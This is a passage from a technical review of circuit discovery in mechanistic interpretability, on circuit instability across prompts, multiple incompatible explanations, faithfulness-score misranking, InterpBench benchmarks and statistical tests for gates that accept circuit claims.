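Wu and colleagues consider the third kind of variation mostly harmless. On one prompt, the distance between f and 1 was 0.27 with 31 edges and rose to around 80 as they added more. Such extreme values occurred mainly where the full model barely responded to the difference between the clean and corrupted prompts, which makes the denominator of f tiny. The unnormalised gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. A weak response also comes from many edges that each contribute a little, so a circuit of fixed size captures less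 of it. A gate that scores prompts one by one should therefore also measure the unnormalised gap.

### Paraphrases that changed circuits less than resampling did

Méloux and colleagues reached a different result on wording. They ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using three tasks: identifying indirect objects, subject–verb agreement, and predicting a year later than the one in the prompt. In the bootstrap condition, they resampled the prompts with replacement 100 times and repeated the whole circuit search each time. In two other conditions, they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts. They measured the average Jaccard index between circuits and the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differed from the model's.

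The published averages include subject–verb agreement for the first two conditions but not for paraphrasing, which the researchers did not try on that task. The right-hand columns therefore average only the five model and task pairs common to all three conditions.

| Condition | Jaccard index, published | Error, published | Jaccard index, shared cases | Error, shared cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
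| Bootstrap | 0.56 | 44% | 0.43 | 38% |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 30% | 0.75 | 16% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% | 0.80 | 15% |

Méloux and colleagues found that paraphrasing changed the circuits least, whereas Wu and colleagues found almost disjoint circuits for some templates. The results may differ because Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts, while Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. If each paraphrased dataset mixes wordings, the averages could be similar even if the wordings use different circuits.

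The bootstrap figures may also exaggerate the instability of circuits that could pass a gate. On the indirect-object task, the bootstrap circuits in the two Llama models disagreed with the full model on 66% and 69% of prompts, so they explained very little of its behavior. On new datasets the error was only 15% and 22%, which suggests that the prompts differed in some other way too.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Only one of their eight model–task combinations met this threshold, GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement, which scored 1.00. That result looks odd because the paper also lists a KL divergence of zero and an 8% error for it. If the KL divergence were zero, the circuit's predictions would match the full model's, and the error would be zero too.

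This rule would need a limit on circuit size to work as a gate, because any two circuits that each keep 90% of the edges have a Jaccard index of at least 0.8. Two random circuits of that size average about 0.82. Stability under resampling is also a test of the first kind, since every resample would yield the fifth-token circuit.

### Overfitting, or a model that computes differently

A circuit's failure on a new wording can mean either that the model uses the same mechanism for both wordings and the circuit captured only what the original prompts required, or that the model uses a different mechanism for the new wording.

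The best evidence that circuits really differ between prompts comes from *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026). Its method traces a circuit from a single run on one prompt, without corrupted inputs. It works backwards from the answer and identifies, for each head, which earlier components made it attend where it did and along which directions they wrote. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for indirect objects formed two clean clusters, depending on which name came first. In Pythia-160M, they clustered by wording. Noise in individual traces would be unlikely to produce such neat clusters.

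One of GPT-2's name movers received very different signals in the two cases. When the recipient came second, as in "Jack and Kelly", four heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the name mover attended to that mark. When the recipient came first, the name mover relied on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 had a description that passed a statistical test, so the details are less certain than the clusters. An earlier study with sparse autoencoders, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), also found subtle differences between the two orders.

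But in Rai and colleagues' tests, the GPT-2 circuit found on prompts with the recipient second scored 0.55 on prompts with the recipient first, close to the 0.59 scored by the circuit found on those prompts. Both findings can be true, because the same edges can carry different signals. In that case the list of edges, which is all a faithfulness score tests, transfers to the other name order, but an account of which signals the name mover uses does not.

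Different edges are weak evidence of different computations, since structurally different circuits can have the same function. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, show how to check. They varied how common the words were in a simple copying task and found 75 circuits in five Pythia models. Circuits for common and rare words differed slightly more than repeated searches on the same kind of words did. The researchers then ran three tests that would work equally well for wordings:

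1. They added the edges unique to one group of words to a core that all the circuits shared. If those edges did something special, they should mainly have helped their own group. The average gain on the other groups was 81–97% as large.
2. They swapped internal activations between groups, and found them interchangeable.
3. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recite a memorised answer after another. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the same tests detected the difference. The lack of a difference for common and rare words is therefore unlikely to mean that the tests were too weak.

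None of these tests directly checks for overfitting. One way to do so is to disable, in the full model, the components that are in the circuit for wording B but not in the circuit for wording A. If performance on A falls, the circuit for A left out something the model uses on A's prompts. If performance falls only on B, the model probably handles the two wordings differently. Backup components can hide the effect, as they do in completeness tests.

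How much circuits overlap across prompts can also depend on the size of the units. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task and collected the parts that appeared in at least half of those circuits. These common parts made up a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit when the units were heads and MLP layers, but 3.9% when they were single neurons. With the larger units, however, disabling another task's circuit hurt accuracy almost as much as disabling the task's own, with an average gap of 0.7 percentage points. Two wordings whose circuits share most of their heads and MLP layers may therefore share only components that the model uses for many tasks.

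### The scope a claim should state

A claim based on an overfitted circuit needs correcting even for the original wording. If the model instead works differently on other prompts, the claim may be right but too broad. "GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects this way" would then be narrowed to "GPT-2 small does this when the recipient is the second of two names, in these 15 templates, compared with prompts that replace the repeated name."

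Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This makes sense as a research goal, since human categories may not match the model's. But it is circular as a rule for an acceptance gate, because a contributor could claim that any prompt on which the circuit fails belongs to a different task. Rai and colleagues also want the model's own computation to determine a circuit's scope, but they leave open how to assign new prompts to a group.

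An organiser can avoid the circularity by requiring contributors to state the scope before the test, in terms that anyone can apply without running the model, such as "the recipient is the second name" rather than "prompts that use this circuit". The organiser can then write new wordings within that scope and keep them private. The organiser needs to replace these wordings from time to time, because with repeated submissions some circuits will pass by chance. Even a certificate that the circuit would survive a few edits to its prompt set would not cover a wording that nobody had written.

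## Contradictory claims that pass the same gate

Two contributors can study the same behaviour and pass the same gate with mechanisms that cannot both be right. Testing more prompts or measuring the score more accurately won't prevent this if several explanations actually meet the standard.

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can single out one value for each of its parameters. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to explanations of neural networks. A standard identifies an explanation only if that explanation meets the standard and no incompatible one does. Two explanations are incompatible if they address the same behaviour at the same level of detail but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. An account in terms of attention heads and one in terms of neurons may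 both be right, so they don't count as incompatible.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network is small enough to test every possible circuit. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 of them gave the right answer every time.

They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. A labelling is valid if each neuron's activations separate cleanly into values that mean 0 and values that mean 1, and each label follows from the labels of the neurons that feed it. The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 valid labellings each, or 45,543 in total.

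An invented example shows how one circuit can have two. Suppose the output is three times the first neuron minus twice the second:

| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

One contributor counts the first neuron as "on" at any value above 0 and the second as "on" only at the value 3. The first neuron then computes OR, the second computes AND, and the output is on when the first is on and the second is off. Another contributor reverses the cutoffs, so the first neuron computes AND, the second computes OR, and the output is on when the second is on and the first is off. Both accounts give XOR, and their faithfulness scores are identical because they describe the same circuit.

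Activation patching can settle this case. If we copy the first neuron's value from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1), the output becomes 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4, which is clearly "on". The first contributor's account predicts this, while the second contributor's predicts "off".

Patching doesn't always narrow the candidate explanations to one, however. Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for places in the XOR network that might implement it. They tested only two algorithms and found 159 placements with a perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm. These placements used only simple assignments of neurons to variables, and the flexible alignment maps described earlier make such matches even easier to find.

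Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of valid labellings rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelling, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network to compute up to four logic gates at once reduced the numbers. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation, and it's hard to see why one extra neuron should disqualify an otherwise good account.

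These networks are far simpler than language models, but Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

### Searching for a second circuit

A contributor can look for an alternative to a known circuit, even though nobody can test every circuit in a language model. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this by penalising a search for reusing edges from circuits it had already found. For indirect object identification in GPT-2, the search found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that share only 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in either. With zero ablation, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. Removing either circuit left the model right on about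 46% of prompts, no better than guessing. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits had accuracies above 91% and overlaps of 5–11%.

Circuits found under a stricter target tend to differ less. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning from different random starts. When they rewarded only the right answer, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6%. When they rewarded matching the model's full output distribution, the lowest overlap was 34%. A gate based on KL divergence should therefore leave contributors less choice of circuit than one based on accuracy, though two circuits that overlap by 34% can still support different accounts.

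Chen and colleagues also found a circuit with three edges that gets 86.7% of the prompts right. It runs from the token input to the first MLP, then to one late attention head, then to the output. Wang and colleagues had labelled this head a negative name mover, which normally works against the right answer. The head probably helps here because the circuit cuts the inputs that determine where it attends. If the head attends equally to every word, it lowers the logit of the repeated name more than that of the other name, because the repeated name occurs twice. A contributor could use this circuit to pass an 85% accuracy gate and claim that the model solves the task by suppressing repeated names.

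Smaller units can also be interchangeable. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested three language models with 1–2 billion parameters on questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" (Scar). For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, such as "Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?" (Simba). The models usually switched to the simpler question's answer.

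Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. For some questions where patching the whole group changed the model's preferred answer, patching either of two subsets with no neuron in common also changed it. This happened on 3 of 10 such questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Two contributors could each report a different one of these subsets as the neurons responsible. Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident in its answer (13 of 15 questions, compared with 4 of 13 when it was more confident), although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

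### Merging claims that disagree

If a gate accepts every claim that passes, the shared results can contradict each other. If it accepts only the first passing claim about each behaviour, the accepted explanation depends on who submits first. Either way, contributors can choose which passing explanation to submit. Someone who wants to show that a behaviour happens in late layers can keep searching until they find a passing circuit that supports that view.

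Contradictory claims have also passed peer review. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two published papers that proposed conflicting mechanisms for the same behaviour. A third paper later concluded that both were partly right but could not be compared directly because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues propose recording which experiments, assumptions and earlier claims each new claim depends on, so that an organiser who withdraws a claim can find the later work that relied on it.

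One reply is that explanations don't have to be unique as long as they predict what a network does and help people control it. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities but give the same predictions. The reply works for circuits when rival claims agree about every intervention people care about, but the two XOR accounts don't. When two accepted claims conflict, an organiser could ask both contributors to predict the result of a patch on which their claims differ, and then run it. If nobody can find such a patch, it does little harm to keep both claims and mark them as alternatives.

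### One behaviour under 15,840 settings

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often reasonable choices of method lead to different statements about the same model. The motivation was the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems reach decisions. Documentation based on circuits would be of little use if a second analyst with the same tools reached a different conclusion.

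Mahale studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and registered the analysis plan in advance. The study varied seven choices: the search objective, the ablation, the corrupted prompts, the evaluation metric, the threshold, the prompt variant and the sample of prompts. Every option came from published code. One search objective crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers dominate it and how large it is.

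The flip rate is the chance that two different combinations give different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here n_c is the number of combinations that give statement c, and N is the total number of combinations. If ten combinations split six to four between two statements, F is 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or 53%.

Mahale found a flip rate of 73.2%. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the combinations, was that the circuit is large and mostly in early layers. The next, from 28.5%, was that it is small and mostly in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their edges. Fixing the evaluation metric reduced the flip rate more than fixing any other choice, but only to 59.4%. Miller and colleagues had shown that such choices change a circuit's score. In Mahale's study, the choices also changed which circuit the search found and what an analyst would say about it.

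Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size. A third of the circuits had 10 edges and more than a quarter had 10,000. Even if a 10,000-edge circuit contains all of a 10-edge one, their overlap is only 0.1%. Size is also part of the statement. When Mahale removed it and compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to an average of 27.1%. Circuits with 2,000 edges or fewer disagreed on 34–58% of pairs, depending on their size, while those with 5,000 or 10,000 edges never disagreed.

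Size also distorts the comparison with random circuits. Among circuits of equal size, those found by the searches disagreed on 27.5% of pairs and random ones on 42.3%, so the searches do pick up something about the model. Across all sizes, random circuits disagreed slightly less often (67.7%) than those the searches found, because a random circuit with at least 1,000 edges touches every head and MLP layer and so always produces the same statement.

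Mahale's threshold differs from a normal faithfulness gate, and how many circuits it rejected depended heavily on the metric:

| Evaluation metric | Combinations that produced no circuit |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.3% |
| KL divergence | 63.0% |
| Logit difference | 67.9% |
| Sufficiency | 77.9% |

Comprehensiveness measures the damage from removing a circuit, and sufficiency measures how well the circuit works alone. Because comprehensiveness rejected almost nothing, it accounts for 52% of the results instead of the planned 25%. Circuits could also meet the threshold without being able to do the task. The smallest ones were right about 51% of the time, which is close to guessing. A faithfulness gate would probably reject many of them, so we can't infer from the 73.2% how often claims that pass such a gate would contradict each other.

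Mahale also proposes a rule that could serve as a gate. Analysts would list every defensible combination of settings and accept a statement only if at least 80% of them support it, or 90% or 95% for stricter uses. The most common statement here falls far short of 80%. An organiser would have to write the list, because contributors could leave out settings that contradict their claims. Agreement can also be misleading, since at least two-thirds of the support for the most common statement came from circuits with 10,000 edges, a size at which random circuits always agree too.

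The study covers one model and one task. Mahale registered a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper came out in August 2026.

### Different circuits that perform alike

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that circuits differed from one search to the next, but concluded that the differences mattered little. Their 75 circuits for copying common and rare words overlapped by 37% to 79% on average, depending on the model. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three searches on the same kind of words. Even so, each circuit did about equally well on the prompts from the other searches. In every model except the smallest, the edges found for at least three of the five word groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

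Bayat Makou and colleagues infer that a search picks one of many equally good circuits. If so, two contributors who submit different lists of edges disagree about the mechanism only if at least one of them claims that the model depends on the particular edges they listed.

They also show that source-level evaluation, the usual way of scoring circuits, can hide such differences. It keeps every outgoing connection from any component that has at least one listed connection, while edge-level evaluation keeps only the listed connections. Suppose two claims both include connections from heads A, B and C to the output, but one also includes a connection from A to B and the other includes one from A to C. Source-level evaluation gives both claims the same score because it keeps all outgoing connections from all three heads in either case.

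Source-level evaluation can also make a poor circuit look good. For Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five word groups had an accuracy of about 12% at edge level and 97% at source level. Across the five models, the difference ranged from 22 to 85 percentage points.

### Why the two studies disagree

Mahale varied the method of analysis on a single task, while Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the main method fixed and varied the words in the prompts. Their results therefore can't rule out that a different ablation would lead to circuits that work differently. The two studies also used different tasks. Copying a word from a repeated sequence may need only one simple mechanism, whereas GPT-2 has several overlapping groups of heads for identifying indirect objects.

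The two studies also counted different things as disagreement. Mahale's statements describe where most of a circuit is and how large it is, so two circuits in different layers would count as contradictory even if they carried out the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested what the circuits do. They also started with better circuits. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy at edge level.

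Mahale anticipated the objection that the circuits might all do the same thing, and answered it with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two circuits are each right on 95% of prompts and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 90.5% of prompts (0.95² + 0.05²) by chance, so kappa is 0. Mahale found an average kappa of 0.015 and concluded that the circuits aren't interchangeable.

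But Bayat Makou and colleagues also found a kappa near zero for circuits from repeated searches on the same kind of words, and 0.15–0.27 for circuits from searches on different kinds. They took this as a sign that mistakes vary between searches with no consistent pattern. A kappa near zero could mean that the circuits use different mechanisms, use the same mechanism but make unrelated errors, or are guessing. Guessing probably explains the result for Mahale's smallest circuits. Kappa can't distinguish between the other two explanations for the largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time.

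A better test would take only those of Mahale's circuits that perform nearly as well as the full model, pair up the ones whose descriptions conflict, and apply the transfer and activation-swapping tests that Bayat Makou and colleagues used. If the paired circuits were interchangeable, the conflict would lie in the descriptions, and "early layers" or "late layers" would be a poor summary of how the model does the task. If they weren't, rival mechanisms would have passed the gate, and the organiser would need an experiment on the full model to choose between them.

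## Testing a gate with circuits known to be worse

An organiser can estimate how often a gate errs by submitting claims of known quality and counting the wrong ones that pass. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) argues that a protocol for checking circuits is valid only if it separates true circuits from false ones in practice. Since nobody knows the true circuits of ordinary language models, researchers either build models around a known mechanism or damage a published circuit.

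### Models with a built-in mechanism

Tracr compiles a program into a transformer, so the true circuit is known exactly. Scheurer and colleagues used similar hand-built programs for their counterexamples to causal scrubbing. But compiled transformers are very different from trained ones. Most of a compiled transformer's weights and activations are zero, and it never stores several features in overlapping directions, which trained models often do.

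Gupta and colleagues produce models closer to ordinary ones by training transformers to follow Tracr programs. They run the program on two inputs, copy one variable's value from the second run into the first, and record the output. They then make the same swap in the transformer component assigned to that variable and penalise the transformer if its output differs from the program's.

Swapping activations only in the components assigned to a variable leaves the spare components untested. For example, two spare components could output x and −x, which always sum to zero, but disturbing either one alone would change the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap activations in the spare components and penalise any change in the output. They train until both kinds of swap give the right result on every validation input. InterpBench contains 86 of these models, 85 based on Tracr programs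 and one on a simplified version of the indirect object circuit.

The InterpBench models resemble ordinary models in some respects. In the layer that Gupta and colleagues plotted, the weights have much the same distribution as in an ordinary model. When they pruned all three kinds of model with ACDC, the accuracy of the InterpBench models tracked that of ordinary models more closely than the Tracr models' accuracy did. But the InterpBench models are very small, and each performs only one task. They also have unusually small gradients, which may handicap gradient-based search methods.

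The built-in circuit may also not be the whole mechanism. Under mean ablation, only its components affected the output, but under zero ablation others did too. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the circuits are "not entirely true", although it also fits the common view that zero ablation is unreliable. The training method allows a fairly harmless explanation. A component outside the circuit can add a constant to the output. Training swaps activations between inputs, which leaves that constant unchanged, but zero ablation removes it.

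### Damaging a circuit without changing its size

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested faithfulness scores on ten InterpBench models and four published language-model circuits in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. Two of the circuits handle indirect objects and Python documentation. A third predicts the letters of an acronym, and the fourth completes phrases such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, a task known as Greater-Than.

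They damaged each circuit by replacing some of its components with the same number from elsewhere in the model. The replacements ranged from one component to 75% of the circuit, with 30 random versions for most replacement levels. All versions of a circuit are the same size, so size cannot explain differences in their scores.

Each version received two scores. F is the faithfulness score under test, and Q is the standard for judging it:

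F = −(average KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's predictions on 100 validation prompts)

Q = share of answers on which the circuit and the model agree, on 100 other prompts

The researchers calculated F with resample, mean and zero ablation. They always calculated Q with resample ablation, using replacement activations from three other prompts in turn. (For Greater-Than, Q is the share of runs in which the circuit gives a valid later year.) If B is the circuit with the higher Q and W the one with the lower Q, then F misranks the pair when

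Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

The table gives the share of pairs of damaged circuits that F misranked.

| Task | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On Greater-Than, zero ablation did slightly worse than chance. In the InterpBench models, the rate under resample ablation ranged from 0.7% to 16.3%. These are not false-acceptance rates, because a gate with a threshold could accept both circuits in a pair or neither.

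Most of the misrankings under resample ablation were small. The median loss in Q was one percentage point, or three answers out of 300 on most of these tasks, which could easily be luck. Across the four language-model tasks, F misranked 5.7% of pairs under resample ablation, but only 0.7% of pairs with a loss of five points or more. Under zero ablation, the figures were 32% and 21%, far too high to be luck.

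Some misrankings also come from the difference between matching probabilities and matching answers. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 52% on one prompt and 99% on another, with "John" getting the rest. Circuit B gives "Mary" 51% and 70%, so its top answer matches the model's on both prompts. Circuit W gives 49% and 99%, so its top answer is the wrong name on the first prompt. B has the higher Q, but W has a far lower KL divergence (about 0.001 on average, compared with 0.15). Many researchers would prefer W, and it's hard to call it a mistake that F ranks W higher too.

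The larger failures don't depend on this difference alone. Geng and colleagues also tried scores based on logit and probability differences. In 5,809 of 151,605 comparisons on the language-model tasks, all three scores favoured the circuit with the lower Q, and in 2,378 of these its Q was at least five points lower.

### Misranking among search results

Geng and colleagues then ran four search methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits each method returned. On the language-model tasks, F misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs under resample ablation, depending on the method. EAP-IG had the highest rate, which rose to 46.2% when the researchers calculated F with mean ablation.

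These rates are higher than those for the damaged circuits, probably because repeated searches return circuits of similar quality. Most pairs of damaged circuits differ greatly, so they are easy to rank. When Geng and colleagues compared only indirect object circuits with one component replaced, F misranked 26% of pairs, compared with 6.1% across all levels of damage. The losses among search results were also small under resample ablation. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs on the language-model tasks involved a loss of five points or more. A contributor who picks the highest-scoring of several similar circuits will therefore often pick a slightly worse one but rarely a much worse one.

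### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute many misrankings to what they call context distortion. Ablation replaces signals from outside the circuit, which changes the inputs to the parts inside it. Those parts may then compute something they never compute in the full model. The three-edge circuit for indirect objects is probably an example, since a negative name mover in it promotes the right answer. A circuit can thus score well because its parts happen to work with the replacement activations.

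To test this explanation, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs from the search results. Each had a loss of at least half a percentage point, and F misranked it on both the validation and test prompts. They left the ablation in place but restored the full model's activations on some of the connections the circuits excluded. They grouped these connections by the component that receives them and tried ten random selections at each of five levels, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. A selection counted as a success if it made F favour the better circuit on both sets of prompts.

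They found a successful selection for 96 of the 100 pairs. For 60 pairs, a selection at the 5% level was enough, typically one receiving component with 17 connections.

This is good evidence that the ranking depends on the activations surrounding the circuit, but weaker evidence that the full model's activations in particular correct it, because each pair's ranking had up to 50 chances to reverse. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of reversing the ranking for any reason, about 95% of pairs would reverse at least once. Success on separate test prompts rules out reversals that depend on particular prompts, but not reversals that almost any change to the surrounding activations would cause. Geng and colleagues did not run matched random controls, such as putting activations from an unrelated prompt on the same connections, or checking how often the same search turns a correct ranking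 into a wrong one.

Restoring activations also doesn't provide a better score for a gate. Geng and colleagues note that the restored signals may give a circuit information it could not compute itself.

### What "worse" means in these results

Q has some of the same weaknesses as F, because Geng and colleagues also calculate it with everything outside the circuit ablated. A "worse" circuit is one that reproduces fewer of the model's answers under resample ablation, and context distortion can affect that result too. The high rates for mean and zero ablation therefore partly reflect Miller and colleagues' finding that different ablations give different scores. If Geng and colleagues had defined Q with zero ablation, resample ablation would presumably have looked less reliable.

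There is some evidence that Q tracks quality. The built-in circuits in the ten InterpBench models scored between 97% and 100%, and damaging circuits lowered Q on most tasks. On the indirect-object task, Q fell from 99% for the published circuit to an average of 48% when the researchers replaced three-quarters of its edges.

Other results are less reassuring. In one InterpBench model, circuits with three-quarters of their edges replaced still had an average Q of 90%, compared with 97% for the built-in circuit. In another, all 30 circuits found by EAP-IG matched the model on every answer, while the built-in circuit matched it on only 97.8%. The search results therefore scored higher on Q than the mechanism the model was trained to have. This is weaker evidence against Q than it seems, because the built-in circuit had 14 listed edges, but Geng and colleagues had to keep 177 to reproduce how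 its components behave. A search result of the same size could contain every edge that matters and still differ from the built-in circuit.

For the InterpBench models, the researchers could have judged each damaged circuit by how much of the built-in mechanism it kept, which does not require ablation. They used Q throughout, partly because it allows for different circuits that reproduce the same behaviour. They acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering the model's mechanism, so their results concern only behaviour.

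### Hypothesis tests from 2024

An earlier study used known mechanisms to check a set of standards before applying them to published circuits. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, defined three strict tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other. Shi and colleagues allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
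- Independence: after the researchers remove the circuit, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt should be statistically unrelated to how well the full model does.
- Minimality: removing any edge should do more damage than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit.

They applied the tests to two Tracr circuits and four circuits from trained models.

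| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Removing about 20% of the edges from the indirect object circuit, and about half of those from the Greater-Than circuit, had little effect on faithfulness.

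The Tracr results show that the tests can accept a correct claim, but Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests accept a wrong one. That error rate matters because a circuit passes the first two tests when the data contain no significant evidence against it, and such evidence is harder to find with few prompts. A contributor who chose the prompts would therefore have a reason to use few.

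The equivalence test also ignores how much the circuit and the model differ on each prompt. One circuit from the first section has a logit difference of 7 on half the prompts and 0 on the other half, while the model always has 3.5. That circuit passes because it outperforms the model on exactly half the prompts.

### Random circuits and random networks

Shi and colleagues also proposed easier tests that compare a circuit with circuits built from random paths between the model's input and output. The indirect object and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Shi and colleagues concluded that published circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random.

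Comparisons based on removing circuits were harder to interpret. On the same two tasks, swapping in activations from corrupted prompts did less damage when done throughout the model than when done only in the circuit. This didn't happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

Beating random circuits of the same size is much easier. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits for copying words with 100 random sets of edges, and every circuit beat every random set. A control that all the circuits pass can't help an organiser choose among them, but it can show what score to expect from chance. In *Query Circuits* (2025), random circuits scored about 0.1 to 0.2 for faithfulness on two sets of multiple-choice questions, so a score of 0.2 on those sets is no evidence of a mechanism.

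Another control is to run the same analysis on a randomised network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists interpretability methods, including circuit discovery, that have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "significant" activity related to emotion because it tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests.

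It recommends running the same analysis on B randomised copies of the network. In the usual form of such a test,

p = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, which meets the usual 5% standard for a single claim. A gate that tests many claims needs many more copies. If 1,000 contributors submit claims that score no better than chance, about 50 will pass at the 5% level. To keep the chance of even one passing below 5%, an organiser could require p to be at most 0.00005, which takes at least 19,999 copies.

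Normalised faithfulness is unreliable on random networks because an untrained model scores "Mary" and "John" about equally, so the denominator of f is close to zero. The organiser would have to compare unnormalised scores or use partly trained copies, which the paper also suggests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself describes this kind of correction as a low bar. If a claim scores better on the trained network than on random ones, the score depends on something the network learned. But two incompatible accounts of the trained network could both pass.

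### Estimating how often a gate accepts wrong claims

An organiser can get a direct estimate by planting wrong claims among the real submissions. Suppose the organiser plants 60 and the gate accepts 3. The estimated false-acceptance rate is 3/60, or 5%. The ends of a 95% confidence interval are the rates at which a result this high, or this low, would have a probability of only 2.5%:

P(3 or more accepted out of 60) = 0.025 when the rate is 1.0%

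P(3 or fewer accepted out of 60) = 0.025 when the rate is 13.9%

That range is too wide to be very useful. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 10% of submissions are right and the gate passes 95% of right claims. If it passes 1.0% of wrong claims, about 9% of accepted claims are wrong. If it passes 13.9%, the share is 57%. With 200 planted claims and 10 accepted, the estimate is still 5%, but the interval narrows to between 2.4% and 9.0%. Even if the gate rejects all 60 planted claims, it could still pass nearly 5% of wrong claims.

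The calculation treats the planted claims as independent. Sixty edits of the same circuit, scored on the same prompts, would share much of the chance variation in their scores, so the real uncertainty would be larger than calculated. The organiser should also submit claims known to be right, because a gate that rejects everything would pass a test made up only of wrong claims.

The result depends heavily on which errors the organiser plants. When Geng and colleagues replaced one component of a published circuit, F under resample ablation misranked the damaged circuit and the original in 24 of 120 cases. When they replaced 20% or more, it misranked them in only 3 of 360. An organiser who plants badly damaged circuits could therefore report a very low error rate for a gate that often misses small mistakes. If the only planted errors are wrong labels on good circuits, a faithfulness gate will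 accept them all.

Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones, because nobody selected them for their scores. Searching for high scores tends to raise the systematic error in a circuit's score, while random damage lowers the circuit's quality with no particular tendency to raise that error. In Geng and colleagues' comparisons with the published circuits, F misranked 18.4% of the search results and 4.9% of the randomly damaged versions. This is suggestive at best, because many of the damaged versions were obviously bad and F misranked 20% of the single-component edits.

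A more realistic test would use a search to produce the wrong claims. An organiser could take an InterpBench model and have the search maximise the gate's score without using one essential component of the built-in circuit. Every resulting claim would be wrong because it omits that component, and the search could exploit flaws in the gate just as a contributor's search could. The estimate would still apply only to small models with one task each, and to searches no better than the organiser's.

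## Worst-case inputs and proofs in place of averages

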